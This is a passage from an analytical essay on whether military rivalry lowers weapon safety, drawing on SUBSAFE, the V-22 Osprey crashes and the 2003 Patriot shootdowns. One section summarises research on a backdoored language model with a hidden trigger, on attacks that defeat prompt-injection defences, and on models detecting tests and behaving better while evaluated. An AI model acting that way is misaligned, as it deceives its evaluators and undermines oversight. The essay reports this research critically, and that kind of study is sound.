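SUBSAFE cannot account for all of the difference. Of the three submarines in the middle row, Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fires, and Stickleback sank in 1958 after a surface ship rammed her. Only the loss of Thresher fits the failures that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

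Near misses give better evidence that flooding was a serious danger. The court listed flooding incidents on eight submarines, including Thresher during its builder's trials. On Ethan Allen, a plug blew out of a pipe and water sprayed the electrical switchboards, causing small fires. With this many floods, the navy was likely to lose another boat eventually. SUBSAFE probably prevented at least one such loss, though nobody can say how many.

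### USS Scorpion and the work that could wait

The only submarine the navy lost after 1963 was USS Scorpion, which sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The navy had not yet certified her under SUBSAFE. She was due to receive the safety improvements during an overhaul at Norfolk in 1967, but EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)* reports that the navy, on a tight schedule, drastically cut the work to return her to sea sooner.

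The navy sometimes put off part of the safety work until a later overhaul because of "urgent operational commitments", according to an explanation quoted in an account in the Congressional Record (1999). The account also cites a confidential memorandum from April 1968, a month before Scorpion was lost, according to which the navy did not expect to certify the submarine fully until 1974.

Even after Thresher, the navy was willing to delay safety work to keep submarines at sea. But it did not allow a boat with only the minimum package of safety work to dive to her full designed depth. This limit gave the shortcut an immediate drawback that commanders could see. The Portsmouth yard, by contrast, had lost nothing by skipping the tests in 1962.

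The deferred work may have had nothing to do with the sinking. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. IUSSCAA's *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018) argues that hydrogen from the main battery exploded, which would support Sullivan, but other analysts have suspected a torpedo. Scorpion is therefore better evidence about the navy's priorities than about the effects of poor testing. Its loss also qualifies the navy's claim that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, because postponing certification keeps some of the riskier boats out of that statistic.

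### The Soviet record

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre writes that the Soviet and Russian submarine force has had a much higher accident rate than the American one. He gives no figures, and he cites two press articles rather than a calculation of accidents per boat or per year at sea. Sinkings are easier to compare, because a navy can hide a fire or a reactor leak more easily than the loss of a submarine. The US Navy lost no nuclear submarines after Scorpion, whereas the Soviet navy lost four to accidents between 1970 and 1989:

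| Submarine | Year | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-8 | 1970 | Fire, followed by flooding, in the Bay of Biscay | 52 |
| K-429 | 1983 | Flooded through open ventilation valves during a test dive | 16 |
| K-219 | 1986 | Explosion in a missile tube in the Atlantic | at least 4 |
| K-278 Komsomolets | 1989 | Fire in the Norwegian Sea | 42 |

K-429 sank in shallow water, and the Soviet navy later raised her. The four Soviet accidents killed about half as many people as the 228 who died in Thresher and Scorpion, so the American record is not better by every measure. The clearest difference is that Soviet submarines continued to sink after the last American sinking in 1968.

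The gap between the Soviet and American safety records is wider when reactor accidents are included. In 1961 the reactor cooling system of the Soviet missile submarine K-19 failed in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup system, so the crew had to build one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman testified in 2003 that American nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. He may have been biased because he directed the program, but a serious reactor accident on an American warship would have been hard to keep secret for 50 years.

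Common explanations of the Soviet safety record include hurried construction, poorly prepared crews and risky designs. By most accounts, Soviet leaders rushed K-19 into service to answer American missile submarines. K-429 sailed with a crew the navy had assembled at short notice from several boats. K-219 carried missiles with liquid fuel, which could react violently if seawater leaked into a missile tube, whereas American submarines carried solid-fuel missiles. The use of liquid fuel may have reflected what Soviet industry could build rather than a decision to accept more danger.

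K-19 comes closest to fitting the race-to-the-bottom argument, because pressure from the United States apparently led the Soviet government to send an unsafe submarine to sea. But the Soviets were responding to the number and power of American submarines, not to American carelessness. The case therefore supports the claim that rivalry can reduce safety, but not the further claim that each side's cuts to safety cause the other's.

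Secrecy prevents a proper comparison of accident rates. The Soviet Union had more nuclear submarines by the end of the Cold War, so a fair comparison would need each navy's time at sea and a complete list of its accidents. The Soviet government kept the K-19 accident from the public for almost three decades. The American record has gaps too. The US Navy released the Thresher inquiry in full only after a lawsuit, and CBS News reported on the judge's order 57 years after the accident.

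### Why the US Navy did not follow

The submarine case is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument, in which rivals keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other. The United States raised its standards during intense competition and kept them high, while the Soviet Union continued to lose submarines. The American choice resembles the version of the two-state game in which the harm from accidents outweighs the advantage of rushing. The US Navy had probably underestimated that harm until it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963.

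A navy that is harmed by its own accidents has a reason to prevent them, but this cannot explain why the US and Soviet navies behaved so differently. Americans responsible for building submarines did share the danger. Designers and senior managers routinely join an American submarine on her sea trials, and some of the civilians who died in Thresher worked for the shipyard. But Soviet accidents also killed Soviet sailors and destroyed Soviet boats.

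Safety also made submarines better weapons. A boat that has to surface because of a leak can no longer hide, and one with unreliable pipes cannot use its full depth. Sullivan described mission success as a side benefit of SUBSAFE, and said sailors could concentrate on their task only if they trusted the boat. This advantage reduces the conflict between safety and performance, but it too was available to both navies.

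Publicity is a better candidate, because it differed between the two countries. A joint committee of Congress heard testimony about Thresher within three months of its loss. The navy had to explain the deaths to legislators who controlled its budget, even though it kept most of the evidence secret. Soviet admirals answered to the party leadership and faced no independent parliament or press, so they could lose a submarine without public pressure for reform.

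Another difference was Naval Reactors, the organization that Admiral Hyman Rickover had run since 1948. It was responsible for American naval reactors from design to disposal, and Rickover held authority in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency. An executive order in 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors the same double role and an eight-year term. Bowman said that the organization first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, then chose among them by cost and schedule. If the acceptable solutions needed more time or money than it had, it asked for more. Anyone who disagreed with a proposal could argue the case to the director before he decided.

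After an earlier pipe failure, Rickover required welded joints instead of silver-brazed ones in nuclear systems exposed to seawater, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. He imposed the same rule on pipes that merely passed through the reactor compartment, although he was not responsible for them. The same submarine could therefore have welded joints in its reactor systems and brazed joints elsewhere. Both standards existed in the same navy, facing the same enemy, so a system's safety depended not only on the rivalry but also on who had the authority to insist on stricter standards.

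A powerful safety office can protect the part it controls and still leave the whole system at risk, and Rickover's independence caused problems outside the reactor compartment. At the inquiry, the chief of naval personnel said experienced officers were scarce because Rickover accepted so few commanders of diesel submarines. Thresher's captain and second-in-command had started in those posts three months before its final trials, and neither had served on a deep-diving boat of its kind. Thresher's procedure after a reactor shutdown also cut off the steam that drove its engines. Naval Reactors had developed a way to use the remaining heat for a few minutes of emergency propulsion but had not approved it for general use. Rickover testified that the heat would have been enough to bring the submarine to the surface.

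SUBSAFE relies partly on auditors outside the program, but a separate safety department is not always necessary. Bowman wanted every engineer to treat safety as part of the job and kept only a small group to check that they did. NASA began studying the submarine force's methods in 2002 and lost the space shuttle Columbia the following February. An organization can have serious safety problems even when it has no military rival and has a good example to learn from.

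The United States also had a head start. Its first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, got under way in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet one. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a hostile state may take more risks when it is behind, and K-19 fits that prediction. A richer country with a lead could also more easily restrict its boats while it repaired them. Two navies are too few to separate the effects of publicity, independent authority, wealth and a head start. The case shows that rivalry need not lower safety, but not which of these conditions would be enough to keep it from doing so.

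### Which conditions military AI shares

Scharre compares submarine safety with military AI only briefly, in a note that credits the American submarine force's low accident rate to "rigorous institutional procedures" such as SUBSAFE. Armed forces could copy some of these procedures, including signed records and a technical authority that does not answer to the program manager. SUBSAFE has already adapted to computer-controlled steering on newer submarines. Other conditions are harder to reproduce. No crew or engineer rides in most drones, and an accident may look like an operator's mistake, so a failure puts less pressure on the organization that built the system. Machine learning also makes it harder to define what safety evidence should show. An engineer can specify how strong a weld must be and which parts a repair will affect, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in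 situations where nobody intended a change.

The depth limit may be easier to apply to military AI. A submarine without full certification could still go to sea, but it could not dive to its full depth. Similarly, an army could let a drone search for targets over open water while waiting for evidence that it can tell soldiers from civilians in a city. This restriction would let the army use the drone without pretending that the tests are finished. It would work only if someone other than the drone's program manager had the power to keep the limit in place.

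## The V-22 Osprey and the safety nobody sees

A limit like the one on uncertified submarines protects people only if they know what can happen when they exceed it. The V-22 Osprey had a limit on how fast it could descend at low forward speed. On the night of April 8, 2000, a Marine Corps crew exceeded that limit during an exercise at Marana, Arizona, and the crash killed all 19 Marines aboard. The program had cut flight tests that might have shown how dangerous it was to exceed the limit.

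The V-22 has a large rotor at each wingtip. It takes off with the rotors pointing up, like a helicopter, then tilts them forward and flies like an airplane.

### The crash at Marana

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, air flows up past the rotor about as fast as the rotor pushes it down. The air then circles around the rotor's rim instead of flowing away, and the rotor loses lift. Engineers call this vortex ring state. Adding power, the obvious response to sinking, makes it worse.

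A helicopter in this state usually lands hard, but a V-22 can lose lift on one side only and roll over. The defense secretary later appointed the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which found that the aircraft at Marana went out of control at 300 feet, while moving forward at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet a minute. The manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet a minute below 40 knots. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that investigators put the descent rate at 1,800 feet a minute, still more than twice the limit.

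According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a review by the auditors of Congress, the flight test program began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To save time and money, managers cut one set of tests from 103 flight conditions to 49, and pilots flew only 33 of those. The 16 they missed were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft. The original 103 conditions tested the aircraft's handling more broadly, including vortex ring state, although *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes all of them as tests of that danger.

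Before the crash, test pilots had also made a few descents above 10,000 feet to check the limit, reaching 1,700 feet a minute without finding a problem. The navy then stopped these tests because the team that would fly the aircraft in realistic exercises said the limit was acceptable. After the crash, test pilots went further and entered vortex ring state seven times, at descent rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet a minute. They had less warning than most helicopters give.

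The missing tests were one cause among several. According to DVIDS, the military's media service, the official investigation blamed the rapid descent and poor coordination by the crew of the lead aircraft, and the Marine Corps disciplined that aircraft's pilots. The manual had also put its warning under the wrong heading, partly because the army and navy give opposite meanings to two similar terms for the danger. But the navy's evaluators concluded that the manual failed to warn pilots properly because the testing of fast descents was incomplete.

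### What the buyers could see

The V-22 met all 13 of its key performance requirements, including those for range, speed and payload, but it fell short on reliability and ease of maintenance. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program concluded that "the aircraft performed as it was designed!" It traced the shortfalls to the design stage, when engineers had given reliability about half the weight of range or speed, and handling qualities even less.

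A general can watch a V-22 outrun a helicopter or lift 24 Marines. But a demonstration doesn't reveal whether the aircraft gives its pilot good warning of vortex ring state, because that becomes apparent only when someone flies close to entering it.

Managers also had reasons to avoid hard tests. GAO found that failing one could make a program less attractive and expose it to budget cuts, so managers postponed them and shared less about the results. The V-22 program requested 21 waivers from its operational test requirements, including permission to leave out flight in icing conditions. Some visible requirements were loosened too. For example, the maximum distance for a short takeoff on land rose from 500 to 3,000 feet, but that change was in writing, so a buyer could object to it.

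The Pentagon had planned to decide on full production in December 2000. That month another V-22 crashed, in North Carolina, and killed four Marines. A wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line, and when the pilots repeatedly reset the flight controls, a software fault made the aircraft uncontrollable. Boeing had never tested the software with that hydraulic failure. The Pentagon grounded the fleet and postponed full production, and the panel recommended building as few aircraft as possible while engineers fixed and tested the design.

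The V-22 finally entered service in 2007. Fortune (2017) counted five more crashes and nine deaths in the next ten years. *Osprey's Own Rotor Wash Led to Deadly Crash* (2015) reports that the Marine Corps responded to criticism of the V-22's safety in 2015 by saying it had the lowest rate of serious accidents among the Corps' rotorcraft. Four crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed another 20 people.

### A race without a foreign rival

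No other country was close to fielding an aircraft like the V-22 in 2000, and the panel thought that confrontation between major powers had become less likely. The program competed mainly with other American programs. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had tried to cancel the V-22 in 1989 because of its cost, and only Congress prevented it. According to NPR's *Osprey Report* (2001), Marine pilots complained that the corps had ignored known flaws to win money for full production.

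This was a kind of race to the bottom inside one government. If every program hides its problems to protect its budget, an honest manager loses funding to the others. But the fourth premise of the argument about states, that no authority above them can enforce restraint, was false here. The defense secretary could have ordered the missing tests at any time, but he intervened only after 23 Marines had died in a year.

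If Pentagon officials drop half the tests of a new drone and cite China as the reason, they might have dropped some or all of those tests even without the rivalry. Rivalry could still add to the pressure to cut tests, and the economics of incentives explains how.

### Why hidden work goes first

In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure the results of some tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. For example, a school that pays teachers for exam results may get higher scores but less curious students. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus.

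Suppose a program manager has 100 working days to divide between performance and safety. Each kind of work brings a reward that grows with the square root of the days spent on it, so the first days count most. If *a* is the strength of the reward for performance and *b* the strength of the reward for safety, the manager does best to give safety a share of

*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

Safety gets 50 days when the rewards for safety and performance are equal, 20 when the reward for performance doubles, and 10 when it triples. The time spent on safety falls even though the reward for it stays the same and nobody has decided that safety matters less.

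Rivalry can raise *a*, the reward for performance. A government that fears a competitor offers promotions and money for systems that fly sooner or farther, and hidden safety work shrinks as a side effect. This can happen even if neither state knows anything about the other's testing. Rivalry may also bring a bigger budget, which tends to increase safety work. If the reward for performance doubled but the program had 250 days in total, the manager would still spend 50 of them on safety.

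One remedy in Holmström and Milgrom's paper is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, much as SUBSAFE does. Another remedy is to measure the hidden property, but this takes an enormous number of trials when failures are rare.

### How many trials it takes

A buyer who wants to know whether a drone hits its target about 90 percent of the time can find out fairly cheaply. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the number of trials needed is

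1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

Suppose the buyer wants to show that the drone attacks its own side less than once in 10,000 missions. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no such attack in *n* trials would be 0.9999*ⁿ*. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 30,000, so the buyer needs that many trials without a failure to show it with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate one wants to rule out.

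| What the buyer wants to show | Trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| A hit rate of about 90%, to within 5 points | 140 | 1 week |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 100 | 300, with no failure | 15 days |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no failure | 5 months |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, with no failure | 4 years |

The 140 trials that establish the hit rate are too few to measure the rate of attacks on friendly troops. Even if no such attacks occur in the trials, the buyer can conclude only that they are rarer than about 1 in 47. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, an army that flew 50,000 missions should expect five such attacks.

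The V-22's flight controls were supposed to fail catastrophically no more than once in 10 million flight hours. By the same rule, proving this in flight would take 30 million hours without a failure, and the V-22 had flown 3,883 hours by the end of 2000. The program followed normal industry practice and calculated the failure rate from the predicted reliability of each part, but the hydraulic parts failed more often than predicted.

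Software can go through 30,000 simulated trials in a day, but this helps only if the simulator can reproduce the failure. The contractor's simulator for the V-22 did not reproduce the loss of control that killed the crew at Marana. The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble the missions, since a drone that completes 30,000 flights in daylight may still confuse its targets at night.

### Hidden faults in AI systems

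Machine learning makes that last assumption harder to defend. The Air Force targeting program that failed with a new sensor is one example. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising one in *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, which Nature published in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o, a language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful answers, such as praise for enslaving humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. They then trained a version that behaved this way only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

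Accidental faults are only part of the problem, because an enemy will look for inputs that deceive the system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences in 2025 that were meant to stop people from tricking a language model into breaking its rules or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers designed new attacks for each defence, and most of the 12 then failed more than 90 percent of the time. The original testers had measured resistance to old attacks, whereas an enemy can study the defence first. No number of random trials can measure this kind of safety, because an enemy does not choose inputs at random.

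Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test higher 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a small group of people scored 0.92.

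This matters only if a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and other organisations, found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025. They trained models to avoid covert acts, such as withholding information from the user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of these acts fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the experiments indicated that this awareness made covert acts less common. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than measured. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

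All of these studies used language models, and none tested a weapon. Planning software built on a language model could have the same faults. A simple program that recognises vehicles can't reason in writing about whether it is being tested, but it may still depend on features of the test range, such as clean vehicles and open ground. If a model behaves well only in tests, even 30,000 trials without a failure would not show how it will behave in the field.

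### What combat reveals

Combat might expose such faults faster than any test. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that armed forces lack the direct feedback that companies get from a market. War provides that feedback. An army that flies 10,000 drone missions a month soon learns which drones lose their signal under jamming, run out of power in the cold or miss their targets. Because these faults are common and hurt the army that owns the drones, it has both the evidence and the motive to fix them. The accident at Marana partly supports this view, since only a realistic night exercise revealed how violently the V-22 could roll. But test pilots at 10,000 feet could have found the same fault with enough height to recover.

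Combat is much worse at exposing mistakes that look like successes. A drone that destroys a bus it mistook for a military truck may send back the same final image as a drone that was right. Unless someone visits the site, the army records a hit. An enemy who discovers how to deceive the drone may also save the method for a more important battle. And some systems are rarely used for their real purpose. Software that warns of a nuclear attack could run for decades without encountering one, so war would not usefully test it before the attack it was built to detect.

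Finding a fault also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. GAO reported in 2001 that air from the V-22's rotors could blind its crew with dust and force sand into the aircraft. The V-22 later served in the deserts of Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2015, its rotor wash caused a fatal crash in Hawaii.

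## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and who pays for failure

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. As with the dust from the V-22's rotors, people in the Army already knew about some of the main faults. The Army had selfish reasons to be careful because the victims were on its own side.

The Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It was used in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

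### The British Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were too broad, and a descending jet could meet them. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

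A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF had lost power, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. (If the Tornado's IFF had no power at all, those codes would not have helped, but the inquiry still counted their absence as a contributory factor.)

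The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

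### The Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, near Karbala, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. He had written home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

Two accounts describe how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which agreed. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

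*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person approves, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, to give people time for a second look. On April 2, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but one of the batteries fired because they were in automatic mode. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile locked onto White's aircraft.

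The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people trusted a false track. *Machine Failing* describes how this could have happened at two batteries at once. When neighboring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not an independent check.

### What the Army knew

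Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 that it was relying too much on automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk might be acceptable. In Iraq, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore helps explain where the mode came from, but not why the Army used it in such crowded skies.

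The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that Mode 4's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had revealed it. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had also shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing after the war said electronic means of identification had shown "low reliability".

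Missing tests were not the main problem. In 1983, before the first Patriots entered service, government auditors said the Army considered it necessary to start production even though tests had found major problems. This was during the Cold War, but the auditors' remark does not show that fear of the Soviet Union was the reason.

The Army also had reason to want a Patriot that fired readily. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software timing error kept a Patriot from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A system that waits longer before firing will hit fewer friendly aircraft, but it may let more missiles through. In 2003, none of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged did any damage.

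Whether the Patriot's record looks bad depends on whether one counts losses per engagement or per flight. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) lists 11 engagements by American Patriots, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 flights, two losses are about one in 20,000. Showing that the rate was lower than that would take about 60,000 flights without an accident, by the rule of thumb for rare failures. Exercises could reveal that Mode 4 often failed, but they could hardly measure how often its failures would kill someone in a war of this size.

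The Army may also have had less incentive to prevent the shootdowns than the United States as a whole. Its soldiers were among those the Patriot protected from missiles, while the aircraft at risk belonged mostly to the Air Force, the Navy and allies. The Defense Science Board does not give this explanation, but it would help explain what puzzled the panel.

### What the United States and Britain changed

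The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, reacted fastest. After White's death, it forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

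The Army then changed its procedures so that more people checked a decision to fire, and it trained operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes kept happening, especially when events departed from the script.

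The Defense Science Board also recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the links between air defence systems and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The military was already working to replace Mode 4 with Mode 5. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a note from the Pentagon's testing office, records that the Army, Navy and Air Force had each started a program to buy the new system, and that the office had put all these programs under its oversight in fiscal 2004.

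Britain concentrated on its own aircraft and procedures. The head of Royal Air Force Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

### When other people pay

A failure's self-borne costs are the harm to the state that fielded the system, and its external costs are the harm to others. The loss of the F/A-18 was a self-borne cost for the United States. The deaths of the Tornado's British crew were an external cost, but Britain was an ally whose aircraft the coalition needed.

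An earlier disaster harmed outsiders almost exclusively. On July 3, 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. According to *Machine Failing*, the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had combat experience, had argued in the 1970s for displaying this rate. His supervisor said that the Navy had never asked for it. RCA also had some valid objections, including limited space on the screen.

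Failures can also kill citizens of countries that have no part in a conflict. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that air defences shot down: Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Most of the people killed on Flight 17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine, were Dutch, and neither Malaysia nor the Netherlands was fighting there.

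False alarms in nuclear warning systems put everyone at risk. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the night of September 26, 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then issued further warnings. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and were on alert for retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. If Soviet leaders had believed the system and retaliated, Americans would have died first, followed by Soviet citizens and people in many other countries. In 1979, the United States had begun preparing to retaliate after training data entered its missile warning computers and caused a false alarm.

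Many race models assume this kind of shared disaster. A state that builds an unreliable warning system bears part of the risk itself, so it has a selfish reason to prevent a false alarm. But until a war starts, the harm is only a probability. The Soviet public didn't learn about Petrov's decision for years, so it couldn't demand a better system.

For current AI, it is easier to establish that a system was used than that it caused a particular death. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US forces used the language model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. It helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI's role in any specific case of civilian harm has not been established. To trace a wrongful strike to the model, an investigator would need to know what it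 recommended, what other evidence officers had and whether they would have chosen the target anyway.

### How long a selfish state tests

A simple formula can show how much it matters who pays. Suppose that an untested weapon has a probability *p*₀ of causing a serious accident, and that testing and repairs reduce this to *p*₀ exp(−*kt*) after *t* months. A month of delay costs the state *d*, and an accident costs it *L*. Its total expected cost is

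*dt* + *p*₀*L* exp(−*kt*).

Another month of testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *d*. The reduction gets smaller as testers run out of common faults, and it equals *d* when

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*kp*₀*L*/*d*).

Suppose that *p*₀ = 0.5, *k* = 0.2, *d* = 1 and *L* = 40. The untested weapon then has a 50% chance of causing an accident, testing halves the risk about every three and a half months, and an accident harms the state as much as 40 months of delay. Suppose also that an accident would do 120 units of harm to other people. These numbers are invented, but they show how the state's decision depends on whether it counts the harm to others.

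| What the state counts | Cost of a month's delay | Months of testing | Remaining risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss (40) | 1 | 6.9 | 12.5% |
| Its own loss (40) | 2 | 3.5 | 25% |
| All the harm (160) | 1 | 13.9 | 3.1% |
| All the harm (160) | 2 | 10.4 | 6.3% |

Doubling the cost of delay represents stronger rivalry. A month without the weapon matters more, perhaps because a rival is about to field its own or because war seems close. The state tests for three and a half months less, and the remaining risk doubles. Raising the loss from 40 to 160 represents a state that treats harm to civilians and foreigners as seriously as harm to itself. It then tests for twice as long as in the top row, and the risk falls by three-quarters.

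In this example, ignoring harm to others reduces a state's testing more than pressure from a rival does. Even when that pressure makes delay more damaging, a state that counts all the harm tests for longer than a state that counts only harm to itself and faces no such pressure.

A selfish state might not test at all if its own loss from a failure is 10 or less, because even the first month of testing would do it more harm than good. The loss could be that small for a cheap drone with no crew, but an untested one would still have an even chance of doing 120 of harm to others.

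The formula also assumes that people repair the faults they find. If they don't, as with Mode 4, *k* is close to zero and more testing achieves almost nothing.

### The reply that armies want dependable weapons

People who doubt the race to the bottom can reply that no army wants weapons that kill its own soldiers or fail in battle. A commander gains nothing from fielding such a weapon early, however fierce the rivalry. In the formula, this means *L* is large even for a selfish state.

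Good evidence supports the reply. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, British soldiers could use their Rapier air defence missiles only in self-defence, because they might have hit allied aircraft. Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002) reports the Ministry of Defence's estimate that this reduced Rapier to 25 percent of its capability. The restrictions on Patriot in 2003 had a similar effect. Poor identification made both weapons less useful, so better identification would have made them safer and more capable. The submarine force learned a similar lesson from its losses.

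But an army has to notice a potential loss before it can respond to it. In the 1991 Gulf War there were reports of near misses between Patriots and friendly aircraft, but no aircraft was lost. Hawley says that the Army came away overconfident and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. If an army puts the loss from an accident at 20 when the true figure is 40, it tests for three and a half months instead of seven, the same reduction as when the loss from delay doubles.

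The reply is much weaker for harm to outsiders. An army that wants to win has a reason to make sure its drones recognise its own tanks, but much less reason to make sure they recognise a foreign bus. Some precautions protect both groups, since a drone that wastes fewer missiles on buses has more left for tanks. But a better IFF system that protects allied pilots does less for airliners, which do not carry military IFF codes. An army can therefore have an excellent record of avoiding its own forces and still kill other people by mistake.

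So self-interest can limit the race to the bottom without stopping it. An army will cut safety only so far, because it would suffer losses of its own in an accident. But rivalry still makes delay riskier, even for an army that knows exactly what those losses would be.

### How external costs return to the state

Courts, allies or voters may make a state bear some of the harm it does to others. Suppose they make it bear a third of the 120 in the example. Its own expected loss from an accident then rises from 40 to 80, and it tests for 10.4 months instead of 6.9. If rivalry also doubles the cost of delay, the two effects cancel out and the state tests for 6.9 months again.

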